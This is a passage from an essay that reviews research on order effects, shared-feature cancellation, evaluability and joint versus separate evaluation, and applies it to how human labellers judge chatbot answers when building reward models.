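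Wording can set the direction as well. *Asking comparative questions* reports four studies, with 118 students and 617 other adults, on questions such as whether tennis is more or less exciting than soccer. The answers depended substantially on which of the two came first in the question. Asking people to reject an option instead of choosing one can also matter. Shafir (1992) described two parents in a custody dispute, one of whom had more good qualities and more bad ones than the other. People tended to pick that parent both when asked who should be awarded custody and when asked who should be denied it.

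Developers can remove part of the order effect by randomising which answer comes first. Suppose a response scores 1 point higher than its rival, so that it would win 73% of the time if order had no influence. If the favoured position adds 1 to that gap and the other position subtracts 1, the response wins 88% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, or 69% on average. Randomising removes the advantage of position, but the preference looks slightly weaker than it is.

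Another remedy is to have judges give reasons about both options before rating them. In two studies reported in *Reasons for the Referent*, Hodges had students evaluate college courses or student government candidates, and listing reasons in this way reduced the order effect. The students' reasons suggested that they had judged the options more as wholes and had considered the unique features of both. A labelling screen could easily ask for a sentence about each answer before the labeller chooses. Hodges's findings give no reason to expect this to bring shared features back into the judgement, since the reported benefit concerns unique features.

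### How well the effects replicate

Tversky had already found an order effect in similarity ratings. Two groups of 77 students rated 21 pairs of countries, with the order within each pair reversed between groups. On average, they rated the less prominent country as more similar to the more prominent one than the other way round. For example, they rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. In the formula, α is larger than β because people focus on the object the question is about.

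Aguilar and Medin tried to reproduce this and mostly failed. In their first experiment, 84 students rated countries and animals on a nine-point scale. When the students rated one domain at a time, the average for countries was 5.48 in the direction that should have scored higher and 5.39 in the other. For animals it was 4.88 in both directions. A second experiment, with 261 students and 30 new pairs, found no reliable link between prominence and the ratings. A difference appeared only when the same people rated each pair in both directions, one straight after the other, and it was small (4.22 against 3.97).

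These failures count against a general law that people always focus on one side of a comparison, but they are weaker evidence about preferences, which involve a different task. *Choosing the Hard Way* (Chang, 2024) tested preferences more directly by asking 435 college students to rate two objectively similar restaurants. The study replicated the order effect but not the cancellation effect.

The failed replication is a problem for the worry about reward models, because cancellation is the part of the theory that concerns shared honesty or safety. But one failure doesn't refute the earlier studies. Price may also have affected the result, since the restaurants had different prices and the students significantly preferred the cheaper one, although Chang notes that Ooi (2004) found that adding prices made no significant difference to either effect. At the least, developers shouldn't treat cancellation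 as a fixed property of human judgement.

### When shared features still count

Chernev (1997) found that adding the same feature to both options can change which one people choose, so people don't simply ignore shared features. When some attributes mattered much more than others, shared features strengthened people's preference for the brand that was best on the most important attribute. When the attributes were about equally important, shared features made people's choices split more evenly among the brands.

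One reason a shared feature might matter is that people expect some options to do worse on it than others. *Points of (Dis)parity* found that telling people about a feature both products had made them more likely to choose the product they would have expected to do worse on it. If labellers expect a chatty answer to be less accurate than a dry one, learning that both are equally accurate could help the chatty answer, because it has beaten their expectations and the dry one has only met them.

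Surprise has a similar effect on how alike people rate two things. Ritov asked 48 students to compare ice-cream cones from a shop that sold either 5 or 17 flavours. A flavour counted for more when it was one of 17, and the increase was greatest when both cones had it. By this logic, a shared flaw that labellers rarely see might be harder to overlook than one they see often.

In the similarity research that Ritov reviews, people gave more weight to distinctive features when comparing pictures and more weight to shared features when comparing verbal descriptions. If preferences follow the same pattern, people might neglect shared qualities more when comparing two generated images than when comparing two texts.

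People in a hurry might also give less weight to features that the options share, and labellers paid by the task have a reason to hurry. In *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, Dhar and Nowlis found over five studies that time pressure reduced the influence of shared features on whether people put off a choice. This implies that shared features had some influence when people had more time.

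### Differences that are easy to line up

Ignoring what two options share is different from giving too much weight to how they differ, and the evidence for the second error includes a striking demonstration. Medin and colleagues recount an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1986) in which people chose between two boxes of coloured marbles, knowing that the colour they drew would decide what they won or lost:

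| Colour | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90%, nothing | 90%, nothing |
| Red | 7%, win $45 | 6%, win $45 |
| Green | 1%, lose $10 | 1%, win $30 |
| Yellow | 2%, lose $15 | 3%, lose $15 |

Box 1 is better, with an average gain of $2.75 against $2.55, but 58% of people chose Box 2, probably because the green row shows a loss for Box 1 next to a win for Box 2. Box 1's advantages are spread over small differences in the red and yellow percentages. When another group saw the same two gambles with the colours rearranged so that the better box was at least as good in every row, everyone chose it.

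Both groups compared the gambles side by side, so comparison alone can't have caused the error. The error depended on which differences the layout made easy to see. Length and formatting are easy to compare in almost any two answers, but a false statement in one answer may have nothing in the other to compare it with.

An older experiment suggests that people give more weight to qualities they can compare across options. Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974) asked people to evaluate pairs of students. Both students had a score on one common dimension, such as English skills, and each had another score that the other lacked, such as quantitative skills for one and need for achievement for the other. People gave the common dimension much more weight than they did when only one student had a score on it. Warning them not to do this made no difference.

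A common dimension differs from a shared quality in the sense used for reward models. Both students had English scores, but the scores could differ, and judges gave this comparable difference more weight. The experiment suggests that labellers could weigh honesty heavily when both answers address the same factual question and only one gets it right. Evaluability, psychologists' term for how easily a judge can tell what a single score is worth, may also matter.

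### From lists of features to long answers

*Does matching up features mess up job choice?* (Slaughter and Highhouse, 2003) may be the study most directly relevant to labelling. The researchers gave 216 job-hunting students a choice of three jobs. Two of the jobs never changed, but the researchers altered the third so that it shared bad features with the first and good features with the second. This left the first job with unique good features and the second with unique bad ones, so cancellation should make people favour the first.

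People did favour it, but only when the information was in a simple format and they had not rated the importance of each attribute beforehand. Two long answers are closer to the complex format, where the effect was absent. Rating importance in advance resembles agreeing on the weights of a rubric before reading any answers. This gives some reason to think a rubric could help even if labellers still see the answers side by side, though scoring an answer item by item is much more work than rating the importance of a job's attributes.

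Most of these experiments also left out a step in labelling. Their participants read lists of features that someone had already identified, so a noisy flat was described as "noisy". Tversky describes a feature list as the product of an earlier process, in which a person extracts what is relevant from everything they know about an object. A labeller has to do this while reading. Someone who has never heard of the chlorine problem has no danger to cancel, so if labellers overlook a danger in both answers, that is not by itself evidence that comparison caused it.

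It is reasonable to expect that order can affect labellers' preferences, and that their opinion of an answer may depend on what it shares with the answer beside it. None of these experiments tested whether paid annotators discount honesty or safety because two long answers share it, so that claim is still a conjecture. A simple test would have labellers who know about the chlorine rate answer A next to either B, which shares the danger, or C, which is safe. If the shared danger cancels out, they should be more lenient about the vinegar when A appears next to B.

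## Judging options together or one at a time

Psychologists distinguish joint evaluation, where people judge options side by side, from separate evaluation, where each person sees only one option. People's preferences often reverse between the two. In several well-known cases, people give more weight to the more important attribute when they compare options side by side, which counts against the view that comparison mainly rewards superficial differences.

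### Two dictionaries and two programmers

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary with $10 to $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both would pay more for the larger one, but students who saw only one offered more if it was the like-new one. The difference between the groups who saw only one was weak on its own (p = 0.1), but the change in preference between seeing both and seeing one was highly significant.

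In another study, 112 students set a salary for a programmer who would work in a computer language called KY. The average salaries appear in a later review, *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999):

| Candidate | KY programs written | Grade average (out of 5) | Salary when seen together | Salary when seen alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
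| More experienced | 70 | 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Better grades | 10 | 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

Most of the change came from the experienced candidate, who gained $6,400 from appearing next to someone with far fewer programs, while the other candidate lost only $1,500. Here the side-by-side difference was weak (p = 0.1), but the reversal was again highly significant.

Students answered in dollars whether they saw one option or two, so the response scale can't explain the reversals. These experiments therefore separate the effect of seeing options together from the effect of how judges record their answers. An ordinary pairwise choice mixes the two effects, because judges must see both options to choose between them.

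### Why a number can mean little on its own

Hsee's explanation, the evaluability hypothesis, depends on what people know. Few students could say whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. An attribute is hard to evaluate if people can't tell how good a value is without something to compare it with, even if they understand the value itself. For example, a traveller who knows what $50 is worth may not know whether it is a good price for a hotel room in an unfamiliar country.

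Suppose one dictionary has a torn cover but 10,000 more entries than another. The tear lowers its appeal by 2 points whether or not people see the other dictionary, while the extra entries add 3 points only for people who realise they are extra. People who see just one dictionary can't tell whether its number of entries is high or low, so the torn one scores 2 points lower than the other. People who see both can compare the number of entries, so the preference reverses and the torn one scores 1 point higher.

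In a separate judgement, the effect of a value depends on what the judge knows about the attribute. Hsee and colleagues describe three states of knowledge. Judges who know only that higher is better treat almost any value as middling. Those who also know a neutral point, such as the average, can tell good values from bad but see little difference between two good ones. Those who know the best and worst possible values can place any value between them, and smaller differences begin to affect their judgement.

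To test this, they had 294 students rate a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score on an invented exam, with one of three amounts of background information:

| What the student knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

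Ratings of the lowest and highest scores differed by 0.7 points among students without background information and by 5.3 points among those who knew the range. Among students who knew only the average, most of the difference in ratings was between 1,200 and 1,300, the scores just below and above the average.

If missing knowledge causes the reversals, supplying it should remove them. Hsee asked 202 students to price two multi-disc CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion. All the students learned that less distortion means better sound, but only some learned that most players have between 0.002% and 0.012% distortion.

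| Told the range of distortion? | How students saw them | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Together | $228 | $204 |
| No | Alone | $212 | $256 |
| Yes | Together | $222 | $186 |
| Yes | Alone | $222 | $177 |

Adding one sentence about the range made the separate prices agree with the side-by-side ones. A study of televisions also showed that difficulty alone doesn't produce a reversal. When both attributes were unexplained index numbers, students valued the same television more highly whether the options were judged together or separately. The reversal appeared after students learned that one of the numbers was the warranty length in months, which made it easier to judge than the other.

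This is good evidence for the mechanism. It also suggests that single ratings could improve if labellers first saw examples of a poor, an average and an excellent answer. They may then not need a second answer on the screen.

Comparison might also help most with qualities that have no clear standard. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts scored paintings one at a time and also compared them in pairs, on five dimensions. The experts agreed more when comparing, in at least 14 of the 15 combinations of dimension and painting type. The gain in agreement was largest for overall quality and for *yijing*, the mood or artistic conception of a work, and smallest for colouring. This fits evaluability, although greater agreement doesn't show that the comparisons were more accurate.

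### Paying more for less

People who see only one option still compare it with similar items. In *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998), 83 students imagined receiving a gift from a friend. Some imagined a $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50, and others a $55 coat from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500. On a scale from 0 to 6, the scarf group rated the friend's generosity at 5.63 and the coat group at 5.00.

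That result could seem reasonable, since a fine scarf may be a nicer present than a cheap coat. Two other studies removed the ambiguity by making one option plainly better:

| Option | Price when seen alone | Price when seen together |
|---|---|---|
| 8 oz of ice cream in a 10 oz cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |
| 7 oz of ice cream in a 5 oz cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |
| 24 pieces of crockery, all intact | $32.69 | $29.70 |
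| The same 24 pieces, 7 more intact and 9 broken | $23.25 | $32.03 |

People who saw only one cup of ice cream judged it by how full it was, and people who saw only one set of crockery judged it by whether anything was broken. Only those who saw both options could easily tell which contained more.

These results weaken the case for rating answers one at a time in two ways. A long answer with one clumsy paragraph might get a lower rating than the same answer without it, even if parts of the paragraph are useful and readers can skip the others. (A false paragraph is different because, unlike a broken saucer, it can do harm.) Raters may also judge each answer against what they expect for that kind of question. A decent reply to a hard question could then get a higher rating than a better reply to an easy one, and ratings would not be comparable across prompts.

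The less-is-better effect has replicated well. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated the gift, ice cream and crockery studies with 403 people and found the effect in all three. It was 0.99 standard deviations for the gifts, 0.32 for the ice cream and 0.76 for the crockery. The side-by-side preference for the larger option was 0.33 for the ice cream but only 0.09 for the crockery, where the confidence interval included zero. The replication therefore firmly supports the claim that separate judgements can go wrong, but gives less support to the claim that seeing both options corrects them.

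### When fairness and a clean record lose weight

The earliest demonstration of a preference reversal looks more like what critics of comparison fear. In *Reversals of Preference in Allocation Decisions*, Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992) asked people to imagine a dispute with a neighbour over money. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each of them $500. When participants saw the settlements together, 75% found the unequal one more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher.

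According to the evaluability account, people recognise unequal treatment at once but can't easily say whether $500 is a good settlement until they see $600 next to it. This result is harder to interpret than the salary study's because participants chose in one condition and rated in the other, so part of the reversal could be due to the response scale.

A similar study by Lowenthal, which Hsee and colleagues review, concerned two candidates for Congress. One would bring 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanour conviction, and the other would bring 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. Participants voted for the first candidate when they saw both, but rated the second more favourably when they saw the candidates separately. In both studies, people gave a moral consideration less relative weight when they compared the options. The sums of money and numbers of jobs probably became easier to judge in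 the comparison and so counted for more. Cancellation can't be the reason, since the options differed in fairness or in criminal record.

Bazerman and two other colleagues later proposed a different explanation, that people give more weight to what they think they *should* consider when comparing options, and to what they *want* to consider when judging them separately. On this view, participants thought they should take the larger payment, and resentment of the neighbour's share influenced them more when they couldn't see a larger payment. Hsee and colleagues accept that this could explain the studies of money and fairness. They object that it is often hard to say in advance whether an attribute, such as grades, is a "should" or a "want", and that the explanation doesn't show why information about an attribute's range makes reversals appear or disappear.

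*Beyond Preference Reversal* (Li and Hsee, 2019) distinguishes an attribute's evaluability, or how easily people can judge it, from its justifiability, or whether people believe they ought to base the decision on it. In older experiments, each option was better on a different attribute, so a preference reversal could mean that one attribute had gained weight, that the other had lost it, or both. Li and Hsee instead varied one attribute at a time. Whether a programmer had written 100 or 200 programs is justifiable but hard to evaluate, and it had more effect when people saw the candidates together. Whether a candidate belonged to a minority group that faces discrimination is easy to notice but hard to justify as a reason, and it had more effect when people saw one candidate alone. Four experiments, one in a natural setting, supported this pattern. Comparison can therefore reduce the influence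 of attributes that people don't think should affect their decisions.

### Differences that matter less afterwards

Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue in *Distinction Bias* that people who compare options overestimate how much some differences will matter once they have only one of them. For example, a buyer comparing a 3,000-square-foot house with a 4,000-square-foot one may care a great deal about the difference but hardly think about it after moving in.

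In one of their studies, 249 students imagined trying to sell a book of their own poems on campus. Some saw four possible sales figures and predicted how happy each would make them. Others saw one figure and said how they would feel. The scale ran from 1 to 9:

| Copies sold | Happiness, all four figures seen | Happiness, one figure seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
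| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Selling 240 copies instead of 80 was worth 5.2 points to students who saw all the figures and 0.7 to students who each saw only one. Selling 80 copies instead of none was worth 1.7 points to the first group and 5.0 to the second. Hsee and Zhang call the step from 80 to 240 a quantitative difference, because both figures are good, and the step from 0 to 80 a qualitative one, because it separates bad from good. They expect comparison to exaggerate quantitative differences and to leave qualitative ones unchanged or, occasionally, shrink them.

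In a second experiment, which had real consequences, students in China could recall a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or recall a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the failure and the bigger chocolate, and the share was the same among students choosing for somebody else. But students assigned one of the two without knowing about the other were much happier with the success and the small chocolate, averaging 2.41 on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with −0.71 for the failure and the bigger chocolate. The size of the chocolate made no significant difference to how much they enjoyed it.

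Familiarity with the scale removes the bias. When Hsee and Zhang replaced sales of the poems with a professor's grade from A to D, people who saw one grade and people who saw all four gave nearly identical answers, because students know what a B means without seeing the other grades.

*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the original studies with 824 people recruited online. The poem study replicated. The other study asked people to predict how they would feel after working through lists of 10 or 25 pleasant or unpleasant words, and it did not replicate.

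Evaluability and distinction bias describe much the same change in judgement, in which comparison makes people more sensitive to differences of degree. Whether that is an improvement depends on the purpose. Hsee and Zhang advise people to judge options in the way they will later experience them, so someone buying speakers should listen to each pair in a separate room, with a break in between. They make an exception for decisions with aims other than enjoyment. For example, an admissions officer who wants the students with the most potential should compare them. Hsee also describes a novelist who asks a critic to pick the better of two drafts. The critic may pick the one readers would enjoy less, even if the critic shares their taste, because readers will see only one draft. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, notes that the experiments leave open whether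 either way of judging is reliable.

Chatbot users are mostly like the novelist's readers, since they usually see one answer. A slightly warmer or fuller answer could win most comparisons but make no difference to anyone who reads it alone. Judging the dose in a medical answer is more like the admissions officer's problem, because it matters whether the dose is right, however the reader feels about the answer. Anything that helps a labeller notice a mistake is therefore useful.

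### Predictions for people who label answers

For labelling, these theories support the usual complaint about comparison for some qualities and suggest the opposite for others. The predictions below are inferences from studies of dictionaries, salaries and chocolates, and assume that labellers read both answers properly.

| Difference between two answers | Can a labeller judge it from one answer? | Predicted weight in a comparison | Usual complaint |
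|---|---|---|---|
| They contradict each other on a fact | Not without checking | Higher | Reversed |
| One is rude | Yes | Lower relative to harder qualities | Reversed |
| One is slightly warmer | Only roughly | Higher | Supported |
| One is longer or more detailed | Only roughly | Higher | Supported |
| One gives openly dangerous advice | Yes | Lower relative to harder qualities | Supported |

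Tone appears twice because it can differ in kind or in degree. People notice a rude answer without seeing another one, just as they notice the dictionary's torn cover. If a blunt answer is right and a polite one is wrong, single ratings may favour the polite one more than a comparison would. But if both answers are polite, they differ only in how warm they are, and raters who see them together will exaggerate that difference.

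Flattery is harder to classify. Labellers can often recognise it in a single answer, and if they also think it shouldn't affect their judgement, Li and Hsee's results imply that it will influence single ratings more than comparisons. If they see it as ordinary friendliness, this reason for comparison to reduce its influence doesn't apply.

The prediction for factual accuracy needs the most care because Hsee and colleagues assume that people know which direction is better, as they do with the number of entries in a dictionary. A labeller who sees two answers with different dates for a treaty can tell that at least one is wrong, but not which. Comparison gives labellers a reason to check, but those who don't may trust the more confident answer. Seeing mould answers B and C together might make a labeller wonder why only B adds vinegar to the bleach, or it might make the vinegar look like a helpful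 extra. If C had warned against mixing the two, the contradiction would have been hard to miss.

Side-by-side comparison doesn't help people judge a quality that both options share. A shopper can't tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot by comparing two dictionaries that each have 10,000, and a labeller comparing two answers that both recommend vinegar gets no reason to question it. The labeller may even become more lenient. In experiments by Hsee and Leclerc, summarised by Hsee and colleagues, low-quality products seemed more desirable when people saw them together than when they saw them separately, and high-quality products seemed less desirable. People still preferred the same product, so their choices alone would not have revealed the change. If the same is true of answers, two bad ones will get higher ratings side by side than they would alone, which is a problem for any system that collects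 absolute scores while showing another answer.

Labellers recognise openly dangerous advice immediately, which makes it a different case from the vinegar. Willemsen and Keren, cited by Hsee and Zhang, found that negative features influence separate judgements more than joint ones. This favours rating responses one at a time to catch plain violations, such as an insult or instructions for a burglary.

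The difference between the formats should also shrink as labellers gain experience. In the purest experiments, each person saw only one option, but a labeller who rates answers one at a time remembers earlier ones and gradually learns what a good answer looks like. Hsee makes the same point about people in the ice cream trade, who know what 7 ounces is worth without looking at the cup. Researchers who test the two formats on chatbot answers should therefore expect larger differences among new labellers and on unfamiliar subjects.

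## Consumer studies that compare choices with ratings

The studies of dictionaries and salaries changed what people saw but kept the kind of answer the same. Marketing researchers have also shown everyone the same products and asked some people to choose and others to rate, and preferences still reversed. Whether people choose or rate can therefore change how they weigh qualities, as well as how much of their judgement the data record.

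### Prices, brand names and practical reasons

Nowlis and Simonson (1997) distinguish two kinds of attribute in *Attribute-task compatibility as a determinant of consumer preference reversals*. A comparable attribute, such as price, lets people easily work out a precise difference between products. An enriched attribute, such as a brand name, is harder to compare but often tells people more when they consider a product by itself. They theorize that people give more weight to comparable attributes when comparing products directly and to enriched attributes when evaluating each product individually.

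Nowlis and Simonson explain that marketing researchers had traditionally assumed that ratings and choices would show the same preferences. For example, if 60% of shoppers rated themselves more likely to buy brand A than brand B, about 60% should also choose A over B.

A series of experiments contradicted this assumption. In one described by Hsee and colleagues, people who had to choose one of several microwave ovens favoured cheap models, such as a $139 Goldstar, while people who rated how likely they were to buy each oven favoured expensive ones, such as a $179 Panasonic. Both groups saw all the ovens together, so the reversal must have come from whether they were asked to choose or to rate. Someone choosing can easily see that the Panasonic costs $40 more and consider whether the name is worth it, while someone rating the Panasonic can rely largely on its reputation.

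Evaluability doesn't easily explain this reversal, since most shoppers already know roughly what a microwave costs. Telling people that prices ranged from $99 to $299 didn't weaken the reversal, though Hsee and colleagues point out that such a wide range may have made a $40 difference seem less important.

In chatbot answers, length and the number of steps or sources are comparable attributes. Sound reasoning and an authoritative tone are both more like enriched attributes. If the theory carries over, labellers will give more weight to what they can count when they compare answers, and to their overall impressions, which can also be misleading, when they rate them.

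People may also choose what they can justify. Okada found that people tended to rate a pleasurable product more highly than a practical one when they saw each one alone, but to choose the practical one when they saw both together. An entertaining answer might likewise do better when rated alone than when compared with a drier, more useful one.

The best-known difference between choosing and other methods is the prominence effect, in which people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment by Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) on hiring a production engineer. Candidate A scored 86 for technical skill and 76 for human relations, and candidate B scored 78 and 91. Most people chose A. Other people did a matching task, in which they filled in a missing score to make the two candidates equally attractive. Someone who thought B needed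 85 for human relations to equal A, for example, should prefer the real B, who had 91. The scores people filled in typically implied a preference for B.

### Ski trips with a known right answer

None of these experiments can show which answer was a mistake, because there is no correct preference between a Goldstar and a Panasonic. Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002) solved this problem in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task* by asking people to apply somebody else's preferences. They had 80 MBA students imagine working for a company that sells ski holidays. Bar charts showed how much the company valued each feature of a trip, and the students judged trips by those values. The students earned $10 for taking part and around $5 more depending on their accuracy.

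Each trip had five attributes with three levels each. In the basic version, the attributes and their weights were:

| Attribute | Worst, middle and best level | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $900, $600, $300 | 36% |
| Slope quality | 70, 80, 90 | 28% |
| Chance of excellent snow | 50%, 70%, 90% | 16% |
| Travel time | 6, 4, 2 hours | 11% |
| Nightlife | Poor, fair, good | 9% |

The students first practised, with feedback, on trips that differed in two attributes. For example, they had to say what price would make a trip with a 90% chance of good snow as valuable as a $300 trip with a 50% chance. The answer was $570. The charts showed values as bars without numbers, so the students had to judge the bars' lengths, but the bars stayed on the screen throughout.

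Each student then did three tasks in random order, with 18 judgements in each. They rated single trips from 1 to 9, chose the best of three trips, and matched pairs of trips by filling in a price that would make them equally valuable. Some students saw a version with different labels on the two most important attributes, such as waiting time at the lift instead of cost. The change in labels made little difference to the results, so the students seem to have put their own priorities aside.

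**Recovering the weights.** Huber and colleagues worked backwards from the students' answers to the values that best explained them. For ratings, a regression gave each level of each attribute the number of points that best predicted the scores. For matching, a similar regression predicted the differences in price from the other differences between the trips. For choices, they used multinomial logit, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to three options:

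P(A chosen from A, B and C) = e^r(A) / ( e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C) ).

With two options, this becomes σ( r(A) − r(B) ). The students' choices therefore produced weights much as labellers' choices produce a reward model. The analysis pooled all the students' answers, so it shows average biases but not how much individuals differed.

**Measuring the errors.** One measure was the weight of each attribute, meaning the difference in value between its best and worst levels as a share of the total for all attributes. Another was the low-end weight, the share of an attribute's value that comes from improving it from the worst level to the middle one:

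low-end weight = ( V_middle − V_worst ) / ( V_best − V_worst ).

In this study, which Huber and colleagues call linear, both steps had the same value, so the correct low-end weight was always 50%.

They then ran a study with non-linear values and 60 more MBA students. Cost still had equal steps, but for two of the other attributes most of the value came from avoiding the worst level, and for the other two most came from reaching the best. Half the students saw this pattern reversed. This version tested whether people could follow more complicated values, and whether matching was accurate or merely made every step equal.

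### Errors in choosing, rating and matching

The table gives each error as a percentage of the correct weight, so +39% means that a low-end weight of 50% rose to about 70%:

| Study and measure | Choosing | Rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: most important attribute | −7% | −9% | +46% |
| Linear: low-end weight | +39% | +18% | +6% |
| Linear: seconds per judgement | 19 | 11 | 26 |
| Non-linear: most important attribute | −9% | −21% | +23% |
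| Non-linear: low-end weight | +30% | +21% | −5% |
| Non-linear: seconds per judgement | 48 | 20 | 53 |

Students gave too much weight to the worst levels when they rated trips, and even more when they chose between them. Psychologists call this overweighting a negativity effect. The difference between choosing and rating was statistically significant in the linear study, but smaller and not significant in the non-linear study. The evidence that choosing exaggerates bad levels more than rating does is therefore weaker than the evidence that both exaggerate them.

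Suppose two attributes each add 0, 1 or 2 points at their worst, middle and best levels. A trip at the middle level on both is worth 2 points, the same as a trip that is best on one and worst on the other. When choosing, the students in the linear study overvalued middle levels by an amount that would make each one count as about 1.4 points here. The even trip would then get 2.8 points, while the uneven one would still get 2. A reward model that learned this pattern from labellers would prefer an answer without weak spots to an equally good answer with one great strength and one weakness.

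Huber and colleagues suggest two causes. People may treat the middle level as a reference point and feel a drop below it more strongly than an equal gain, which could affect both ratings and choices. When choosing, people may also rule out any trip with a bad level before they consider its strengths. Random mistakes don't explain the effect, since simulated noise blurred the differences between levels but never produced negativity.

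In the non-linear study, negativity was strongest for attributes whose value came mostly from reaching the best level. The error was smaller or reversed for attributes whose value came mostly from avoiding the worst level. This may partly reflect a tendency to treat the steps between levels as more equal than they were. But that alone would have raised some low-end weights and lowered others, and on average they rose. Ratings were the least sensitive to the shape of the company's values, probably because students found it hard to translate several considerations into a number from 1 to 9.

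When choosing, the students gave the most important attribute slightly too little weight, though not significantly so. Earlier research had suggested that choosing would exaggerate that attribute, which is known as the prominence effect. In both ratings and choices, the students weighted the three most important attributes more equally than they should have. Where two correct weights differed by 10 percentage points, the students' weights differed by about 7 in the linear study and 6 in the non-linear one.

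This doesn't rule out a prominence effect in labelling. Most earlier experiments used two attributes and asked for people's own preferences. The students had five attributes and a chart that reminded them of every one, whereas labellers working from general instructions could more easily focus on a single quality.

**Too much weight on the price in matching.** Matching largely avoided negativity, and in the non-linear study it followed the company's uneven steps well. But it greatly exaggerated the importance of the attribute the students had to fill in. A likely reason is that people start from the price they can see and don't move far enough from it. In the practice example, someone who started at $300 and stopped at $480 would have valued the better snow at $180 instead of $270, which makes money look more important than it was.

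Confidence was a poor indicator of accuracy. In the linear study, students were most confident when choosing, although choosing produced the most negativity. Their average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 63 for choosing, 57 for rating and 43 for matching.

### How similar the task is to labelling

The students were in much the same position as labellers, who are also paid to apply a company's priorities to options they won't use themselves. The students followed the company's values fairly well with all three methods, which is encouraging, but their remaining errors were systematic, so collecting more answers of the same kind wouldn't remove them.

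Labelling is harder than the students' task in other ways. The students didn't have to find a trip's flaws themselves, could see the correct weights, and received feedback during practice. Huber and colleagues designed the task to isolate errors in expressing known values, and they expect larger errors where the values are less clear.

Students also chose among three trips, while most labellers compare two answers. Ruling out options with an obvious flaw saves more effort when there are more options, so negativity might be weaker when people compare only two. The matching task began with a choice between two trips, but Huber and colleagues didn't analyse those choices separately. Because students rated one trip at a time but chose among three, the study can't separate the effect of seeing several trips from the effect of having to choose.

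The study's most important limitation for the worry about shared qualities is that it can't show whether people overlook a danger that all the options share. Each set of three trips contained the worst, middle and best level of every attribute, so no two trips in a set had the same level of any attribute. The study does suggest that labellers will mark an answer down heavily for a danger they notice only in that answer. A labeller who knew about the chlorine and saw mould answer B next to the safe answer C would probably not be too lenient towards B.

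This is hard to reconcile with Willemsen and Keren's finding that negative features matter more in separate judgements than in joint ones. The students in the ski study could see a chart of every level even when they rated a single trip, which may have removed some of the usual difference. Neither result justifies a general rule that comparison makes people neglect serious flaws.

### Attention and salience in survey experiments

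Political scientists and marketers often use conjoint experiments, in which people choose between profiles of candidates or products with randomly assigned attributes. An attribute's effect is the average change in a profile's chance of being chosen when that attribute changes. Fu and Li (2024), in *A Formal Theory of Survey Experiment Generalizability*, ask when effects measured this way match those outside the survey. They distinguish attention, which determines what people consider, from salience, which affects how much weight each consideration gets.

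**Amplified effects.** Suppose a voter's evaluation of a candidate is a weighted sum of attributes, with weights α_1, α_2 and so on that add up to 1. A survey lists only the first k of them. If the voter considers nothing else and keeps the same ratios between the weights, the effect of every listed attribute grows by a factor of

1 / ( α_1 + α_2 + … + α_k ).

If gender and age each have a tenth of the weight in a real election, a survey that lists only those two will multiply their effects by five. This would happen even if people saw one candidate at a time, so comparison doesn't cause it. A survey like this is closer to a rubric than to a labeller's comparison, because a labeller sees the whole answer, while a rubric gives all the weight to a few listed criteria.

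How much an attribute stands out depends on the options being compared. Fu and Li measure this salience as the distance between an option's value on the attribute and the average of the two options' values, divided by that average. They then rank the attributes by salience and reduce the weights of those that stand out less.

Suppose a guest compares two hotel rooms. Room A scores 6 for location and room B scores 4, and each point is worth 1 to the guest. Both rooms offer four kinds of pillow, and each extra kind is worth 0.1. The two attributes start with equal weights, but the guest halves the weight of the less salient one, which gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3 after rescaling. Location is more salient at first because the rooms offer the same number of pillow types, so A leads by 2/3 × 2 = 1.33. If A now offers seven kinds of pillow, pillows have a salience of 1.5 / 5.5 = 0.27, compared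 with 1 / 5 = 0.20 for location. The weights switch, and A's lead falls to 2/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 2 = 0.87, because the extra pillows draw the guest's attention away from A's much better location.

The same could happen if a conspicuous but minor improvement to an answer distracted labellers from its greater accuracy. In this model, an attribute on which both options are equal has zero salience and therefore ranks last.

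In an earlier version of their paper, Fu and Li also argued that salience can change which attributes appear most important. They revised and retitled the paper in April 2026. The current abstract presents amplification and unstable signs as the two main results, and does not mention this claim or the earlier version's empirical tests.

Those tests gave mixed support to the theory. Across 67 existing experiments on choosing political candidates, a candidate's gender had a smaller effect when the profiles listed more attributes, as amplification predicts. Fu and Li also ran two experiments, each with 1,200 people in the United States. In one, they set the attributes at random. In the other, they kept the differences between candidates small, for example by pairing a 52-year-old only with someone aged 40 or 60. The estimated effects of gender were:

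| Differences between candidates | 2 attributes | 4 attributes | 6 attributes | 8 attributes | 10 attributes |
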